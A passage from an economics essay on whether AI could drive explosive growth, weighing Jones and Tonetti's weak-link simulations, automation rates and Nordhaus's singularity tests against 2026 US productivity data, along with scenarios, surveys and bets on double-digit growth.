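In the first simulation, AI continues the historical trend of American business as a whole. Growth in output per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075 in the March version. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

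If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. But in the first simulation, the economy's path is for 75 years indistinguishable from the one under full automation.

The numbers have moved between versions. The most recent ones come from a talk Jones gave in May.

| Result | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
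|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person in 2060 if history continues, compared with steady growth | 19% higher | 13% higher | 15% higher |
| Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers | not included | 9.6% | 13% |

The main change to Jones and Tonetti's paper was the computer scenario, added in March. Before then, the paper had output only 4% higher by 2040, with any growth explosion hard to detect until after 2100. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), written before the change, blamed weak links for most of the gulf between economists and AI researchers. The gulf is narrower now that Jones and Tonetti have a case in which growth explodes within decades. By July they had also lowered the elasticity to 0.2, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response by the blogger Bayesian Investor to another of Jones's talks.

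The 2060 date for an explosion comes from a computer scenario that begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, or 4.7% in the May figures, and American output per person has been growing much more slowly than that. The date is less useful than the scenario's finding that an explosion takes about 40 years once machines everywhere start improving like computers. If that happened in 2030, the explosion would come around 2070, or somewhat sooner because machines would already be doing more of the tasks.

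The first simulation is also less reassuring than 2.5% makes it sound. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback between ideas and automation in one number. Above 1, growth accelerates without limit. Below 1, growth settles at

population growth × feedback / (1 − feedback)

The computer scenario gives 2.06. The history of American business gives 0.95, so with population growth of 1% a year, economic growth slowly rises toward 19% a year. Because 0.95 is so close to the threshold of 1, small changes make a large difference. By the paper's approximation, with the same automation rate, an elasticity of 0.5 gives about 1.3, which is explosive, while an elasticity of 0.1 gives 0.8 and long-run growth of 4%. We therefore can't tell from history whether growth would eventually explode. The evidence is much stronger that growth will stay low over the next few decades unless automation becomes much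 faster than it has been.

### Experiments, trials and waiting

Benjamin Jones, who worked with Aghion and Charles Jones on the theory of growth explosions, argued in 2025 that the steps of research that are hardest to improve will limit how much AI adds to the supply of ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes this as a case of Baumol's cost disease, in which work that doesn't get cheaper makes up a growing share of the total cost as other work gets cheaper.

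Suppose a field spends half its budget on physical experiments and half on design and analysis. If AI makes design and analysis unlimited and free, laboratories can put all their money into experiments. With an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.2 to 0.5, research output would rise to between 2.4 and 4 times its current level. But fitting a century of progress into a decade takes about 160 times today's research effort. With an elasticity of 0.3, AI could achieve that only if the work it can't do made up less than 3% of research costs.

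Spending more can't always speed up research, either. Suppose a new medicine needs four years of laboratory work followed by six years of trials. If AI finished the laboratory work in a day, each medicine would still take six years, so development would be about 1.7 times as fast. Companies could test many more medicines at once, so the number of new treatments each year might rise by much more than that. But where each generation of treatments builds on the trial results of the last, only five generations would fit into thirty years, instead of three.

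AI could shorten this in ways the example leaves out. It could pick better candidates, so that fewer trials fail, or replace some experiments with simulations, which should be easiest in fields where theory already predicts results well. Even slow medical progress might be very valuable, because longer and healthier lives could matter more than extra output, as Conversable Economist points out.

Human judgment could also slow growth, but probably for less time than physical experiments. Jones writes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, however, Claude already did better than human researchers more often than not.

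Jones and Tonetti's simulations leave out this difference, because research and production go through the same automation process. The feedback through ideas is weaker than in the simulations if laboratories are harder to automate than the rest of the economy, and stronger if research is easier to automate, as software research may be.

### Can automation outrun the weak links?

Weak links stop growth only if they last, and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues proved that fast enough automation can overcome them. In the bakery, every loaf needs every task, but output still doubles each time the share of work that people do halves. If that share halved every two years, output would double every two years.

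Jones and Tonetti's equations make it possible to calculate the speed required. As long as machines' share of income stays constant,

growth of output per person = people's own improvement + automation rate / (1−σ)

where the automation rate is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. (This leaves out other sources of productivity, which have been a small drag in their figures.) The table uses their 0.5% for people's own improvement and shows how quickly the share of tasks that people do would have to halve.

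| Growth of output per person | Halving time if σ = 0.2 | If σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 20 years | 23 years | 40 years |
| 10% a year | 10 years | 11 years | 19 years |
| 30% a year | 3.4 years | 3.8 years | 6.7 years |

At the historical automation rate of 1.7%, the share of tasks still done by people halves every 41 years. In the computer industry, the fastest to automate, it halves about every 17 years. Growth of 30% requires the whole economy to automate at least twice as fast as that industry has, and about four times as fast if the elasticity is 0.3 or lower. The economy would also need more machines, because spreading the existing ones over more tasks would leave fewer for each.

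The table suggests that the low elasticity explains only part of Jones's slow growth, although Bayesian Investor attributes it almost entirely to the elasticity. Tripling the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.6 only halves the automation rate needed for a given growth rate, whereas nothing keeps the automation rate near its past value.

Bayesian Investor's stronger argument is that AI will raise that rate. Past machines each did one kind of work, so every new task needed a new invention. AI systems can now apply what they learn from one task to another, and Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effect. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, think some tasks will likely need people for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated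 building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

There is some evidence of very fast automation, but it comes from work on computers. On Tadepalli's more cautious estimate, each doubling of AI's time horizon, which has taken about 131 days, lets AI do 30% of the AI research work that humans still do. At that pace the human share halves in less than nine months, far faster than any figure in the table. However, the estimate covers only what AI can do on METR's well-defined tasks. Bayesian Investor's claim that the same trend will extend to physical work is mostly a forecast. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

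Fast growth could also come before most tasks are automated. In simulations with GATE, a model of AI and the economy, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* found that growth might exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of useful tasks. Growth above 30% a year required automating 50–70% of them. With an elasticity of about 0.6, which corresponds to the model's default setting, automating 30% of the tasks that people do could raise output at most about 2.5-fold. Growth of 20% a year would reach that limit in five years. With an elasticity of 0.3, the limit is about 1.7-fold, reached in less than three years at the same rate. This surge would resemble the large one-off gain that Erdil and Besiroglu described, and it would continue only if AI kept taking over new tasks.

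Slow automation might not prevent an explosion in the long run either. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), machines improve by gathering data as they work. The share of tasks that people do eventually shrinks more and more slowly, but growth is still explosive once the economy can accumulate machines, while wages stagnate. The result is theoretical and doesn't predict when this would happen, but it shows that growth isn't slow in every model where people keep doing some tasks for a long time.

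Even if humans were no longer weak links, other weak links could still slow growth. Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030. Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources and the time that organisations and governments need to adapt. Jones also warns that AI could do harm sooner than it brings benefits, because damage to a single weak link can stop the whole chain. Someone who used AI to hack the financial system, for example, could cut output long before AI had automated enough tasks to raise it much.

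### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas call economic growth above 10% in the next 10–15 years "extremely unlikely", though they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They point out that even in Anthropic's economic model, growth reaches double digits only in the "extreme" scenario.

The table of halving times partly supports them. With an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 10% would require the human share of tasks to halve every 11 years, nearly four times as fast as in the past and faster than in any industry that Jones and Tonetti studied. Reaching that pace takes time, and new equipment has to be built and installed, so there isn't much room for delay. But "extremely unlikely" still seems too strong. Jones's own computer scenario reaches 13% by 2040, and although its starting point is too high, AI is improving faster than the machines in the historical data did.

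Much of the disagreement comes down to quantities that researchers could measure, at least roughly.

| Quantity | Value that implies slow growth | Value that implies fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.2–0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 0.6 (Epoch AI) |
| Machines' yearly lead over people in productivity | 3.6 points, as in business as a whole | 9.5 points, as in computing |
| Time for the human share of tasks to halve | 41 years, as in the past | Under 4 years, for 30% growth at an elasticity of 0.3 |
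| Arrival of robots able to do general work | 2040s or later | Around 2030 (Bayesian Investor) |
| Share of research costs that AI can't take over | Half, as in the example above | Under 3%, for a century of progress in a decade |

Even economists who expect AI to have small effects can reach very different estimates, depending on their empirical choices. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. They also cite a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel change some of those choices and get 0.7 percentage points.

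The automation rate would be the most useful of these to update. Jones and Tonetti's figures stop in 2023 for private business and in 2017 for most individual industries, so they largely predate AI systems that can carry out office tasks by themselves. A new count would have to record the tasks firms have actually handed over to machines, because a machine that could do a task adds nothing to output until someone uses it.

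## How would an acceleration show in the data, and has one begun?

If machines were starting to make up for a shortage of workers and researchers, ordinary economic statistics should eventually show it. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed seven tests and applied them to the United States. Nordhaus defined a singularity as the point at which growth passes 20% a year.

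### Nordhaus's seven tests

One test is whether products that are quickly getting cheaper, such as computers, take a rising share of consumer spending. If they do, overall growth speeds up. If their share falls, slow-improving products such as housing act as weak links and hold growth back. Nordhaus compared up to 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929 and found that spending tended to shift towards products whose prices were rising. This shift slows growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

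The other six tests concern production. In Nordhaus's model, firms use workers and "information capital", which includes computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, information capital gradually becomes the main input. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that improved by 10% a year, growth became extremely fast after about 70 years, passing 20% a year once capital received about 80% of income.

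| What should happen as a singularity approaches | Reason | US figures in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | Output is growing faster than labour and capital | No: 1.3% a year on average since 1949, with a slight decline |
| Capital's share of income rises | Machines replace workers | Yes: by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Computers make up more and more of all capital | No: 1.5% a year in the 1990s, 0.5% from 2000 to 2012 |
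| Capital grows much faster than output | Firms buy more of what is getting cheaper | No: it grew slightly more slowly |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Other equipment improves more slowly | Yes, but software was still only 1.6% in 2012 |
| Wages grow faster | Each worker has more capital to work with | No: 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% from 2000 to 2013 |

Five of the seven tests were negative. At the trend since 2000, capital's share would reach 80% in about 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate. The published version, Nordhaus (2021), still found no singularity before 2100, according to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*

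But extending past trends in a straight line can't show whether they are about to change. The tests also assume one mechanism. As Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* points out, growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence against a feedback loop between output and ideas.

### The same tests today

Capital's share has continued to rise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts workers' share of nonfarm business output at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That leaves 47.3% for capital. At Nordhaus's trend of 0.47 points a year, capital would reach 80% in about 70 years, close to the original date. The trend began well before generative AI, so the record low is weak evidence of AI's effect.

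Information capital has grown much faster. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts US investment in data centres, computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP). All other private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Information capital therefore makes up about 13% of private investment, and its share of the capital stock should rise too.

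Capital is also growing faster than output, but not by much. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, capital input grew by about 3.0% and output by 2.4%, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*. Wages show no acceleration. Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by 0.7% in the year to the third quarter.

Nordhaus's price test has become hard to interpret. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the New York Fed, reports that demand from AI companies has pushed up the prices of some components, which is making consumer electronics more expensive. Under the test, rising equipment prices count against an acceleration. But the early stages of a real acceleration could also raise chip prices if demand grew faster than companies could build factories.

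### Productivity, raw and adjusted

Nordhaus's first test, rising productivity growth, is the most direct. It also depends heavily on how economists measure productivity.

| US measure | Period | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | Third quarter of 2026, annualised | 4.9% |
| Output per hour | Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Output per hour | End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
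| Output per hour | End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Output per hour | Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Total factor productivity (TFP) | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 1.1% |
| TFP adjusted for utilisation | Year to second quarter of 2026 | −0.4% |

Output per hour has clearly grown faster since 2019 than in the twelve years before, but only about as fast as its average since 1947. It can also rise because workers have more equipment. TFP accounts for the extra equipment, but not for how intensively firms use what they have. A factory that adds a night shift gets more out of the same machines without better technology. The San Francisco Fed estimates that utilisation, the intensity with which firms use people and machines, rose by about 1.5% over the year. Subtracting that turns a 1.1% rise in TFP into a 0.4% fall.

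The adjusted figures are noisy and don't yet include the strong third quarter, but they provide no evidence that AI has started to accelerate technological progress across the economy. Total output shows no acceleration either. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, reports GDP growth of 2.1% over the same four quarters, close to an estimated trend of 2%.

Since the arrival of generative AI, productivity has risen much faster in the information sector than in the economy as a whole, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). AI might be expected to help that sector first, but a small sector can't raise total growth much. If productivity growth rises by four percentage points in a sector with 5% of output, growth in the whole economy rises by 0.2 points.

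Economists at the Federal Reserve disagree somewhat about what may come next. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that AI has had little effect on aggregate productivity so far, and think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, also find no strong evidence of a shift to faster growth, but note that the signals were similarly mixed in the early 1990s, before productivity growth rose for several years.

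### Building data centres and using AI

An AI boom can raise output before AI makes anyone more productive, because building data centres counts as output. Furman estimated this effect by using the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to simulate what would have happened if investment in data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

By the third quarter of 2026 the extra investment was worth 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% because most of the equipment was imported. A $100 imported chip adds $100 to investment and $100 to imports, which are subtracted when calculating GDP, so GDP doesn't change. The accompanying rise in share prices also increased demand, bringing the total effect to about 0.6% of GDP, or a little under 0.3 percentage points a year since the boom began in mid-2024.

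Furman left productivity gains from AI out of this calculation and describes them as "debatable and not large". His model implies that growth would be about half a point lower in the following year if the boom ended and the stock market gains disappeared. The boom could also be one reason raw TFP looks better than adjusted TFP, since extra demand encourages firms to work their existing staff and equipment harder.

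Investment in AI is better evidence of what companies expect than of what AI has achieved. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects spending of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6% of GDP a year, more than the American canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use the spending of the five largest technology firms to infer what they expect from AI. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match the spending. In the paper's model, investment on this scale corresponds to a possible boom that multiplies AI-sector productivity by about 2.7. The companies may be wrong, and even if they are right, other sectors might gain much less.

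### What GDP may miss

GDP counts things at the prices people pay for them, so it leaves out the value of free AI to its users. If someone drafts a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300, measured output falls by $300, unless they spend the money on something else and the lawyer finds other work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out the value of AI that people use at home.

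Free tools for businesses are less of a problem. If one helps an airline fill more seats, the extra trips are counted in the airline's output. Nordhaus estimated that consumers' own purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of GDP. If statisticians understated the growth of those products by 10 points a year, they would understate economic growth by 0.25 points. (Nordhaus's paper gives 0.025, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) A separate estimate put the unpaid benefits of personal internet use at only 0.04 points a year. Errors of this size could hide an early effect of AI, but not growth of 20%.

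Official figures can also understate productivity while firms prepare to use a new technology. Training staff and reorganising work take time and money, but statisticians don't count most of the resulting know-how as output. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that the United States had started to move into the "harvest phase" of this curve. Adjusted TFP nevertheless fell in each of the first two quarters of 2026. The J-curve explanation may still be right, but it is hard to test in the short run because it is compatible with both weak and strong productivity figures.

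### Scenarios, surveys and bets

In a paper for the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios for 2030. They make assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps, then calculate the consequences.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
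| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Workers' share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

These scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for them. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. Putting the answers into the model gave median GDP growth of 5.3%, close to the substantial scenario. The respondents didn't forecast growth themselves, and many may never have thought about economic growth.

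Even in the extreme scenario, almost all the extra growth comes from AI doing office work and from the additional capital that this attracts, not from the loop between output and ideas. AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, partly because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. If growth did reach 15% in 2030, it could therefore fall back once AI had taken over the tasks it could do. Capital receives only 55% of income when the scenario reaches that rate, so very fast growth could begin before capital's share reaches Nordhaus's 80%.

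Forecasters who doubt that growth will be very fast rely more on precedent and physical limits. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, several economists noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Others pointed to ageing populations, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants and expand chip supply.

Predictions from people at AI companies rest mainly on how quickly they expect the technology to improve, and their companies benefit if investors believe them. Amodei's suggestion of 10–15% growth a year is close to the extreme scenario. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100% a year, but two doublings in a decade would also fit his words and require only about 15% a year.

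Moll has backed his scepticism with a bet, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. Moll and Andrew Ho lose if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. They staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At those odds, both sides would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20%. The fast-growth side may think the chance is well above 20%, since their winnings would be worth less to them if incomes had jumped.

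The threshold is so high that Moll would win even if income per person grew by 10% a year for seven years and almost doubled. Moll would narrowly lose in the extreme scenario, because its 15.4% is a continuous rate, equivalent to about 16.6% over a full year. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes another bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders on whether world output will exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% before 2043. A 30% jump in world energy consumption would also count, which avoids arguments about how to measure prices and quality.

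### What would tell the explanations apart

Faster growth alone would not show which model was right, because several of them allow for it. The accompanying changes would be more informative.

| Observation over several years | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| GDP rises and falls with data-centre spending, while adjusted TFP stays flat | An investment boom |
| Growth rises and then falls back, leaving incomes higher | A one-off gain from automating some tasks |
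| AI keeps improving, but its share of spending falls and growth stays near 2% | Weak links |
| Capital's share, information capital and growth all rise quickly | Nordhaus's substitution of machines for workers |
| Discoveries multiply, but productivity doesn't | Obstacles to putting ideas to use |
| Adjusted TFP growth keeps rising across most industries as AI does more research | A restored loop between output and ideas |

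The best evidence for a self-sustaining loop would be growth that kept accelerating after AI had stopped taking over new tasks. This happens above the threshold in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, but not in Jones and Tonetti's model. Both models can produce rising growth while automation is still spreading, so the early years of a boom would not show whether the loop is self-sustaining.

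AI's present effect is also too small to measure reliably. Korinek and colleagues assume that people were using AI for about 1.4% of tasks in mid-2026. Their figures for how much it helps imply that AI had raised TFP by only about 0.3% in total. Whether this total doubles every year or grows by 0.3 points a year, it would be about 0.6% after the first year.

| Year | Added to productivity growth if the total doubles | Added if it rises steadily |
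|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Second | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| Third | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |
| Fourth | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |

The two futures look the same in the first year and differ by 0.3 points in the second, which is no more than an ordinary revision to the data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* in November 2026, then raised its estimate of that yearly growth to 2.4% in December. By the fourth year the gap would be 2.1 points, which would be much easier to detect. Almost all of the divergence between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios also comes after 2027. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's abilities improve and spread, though other economic shocks could obscure the early signals.
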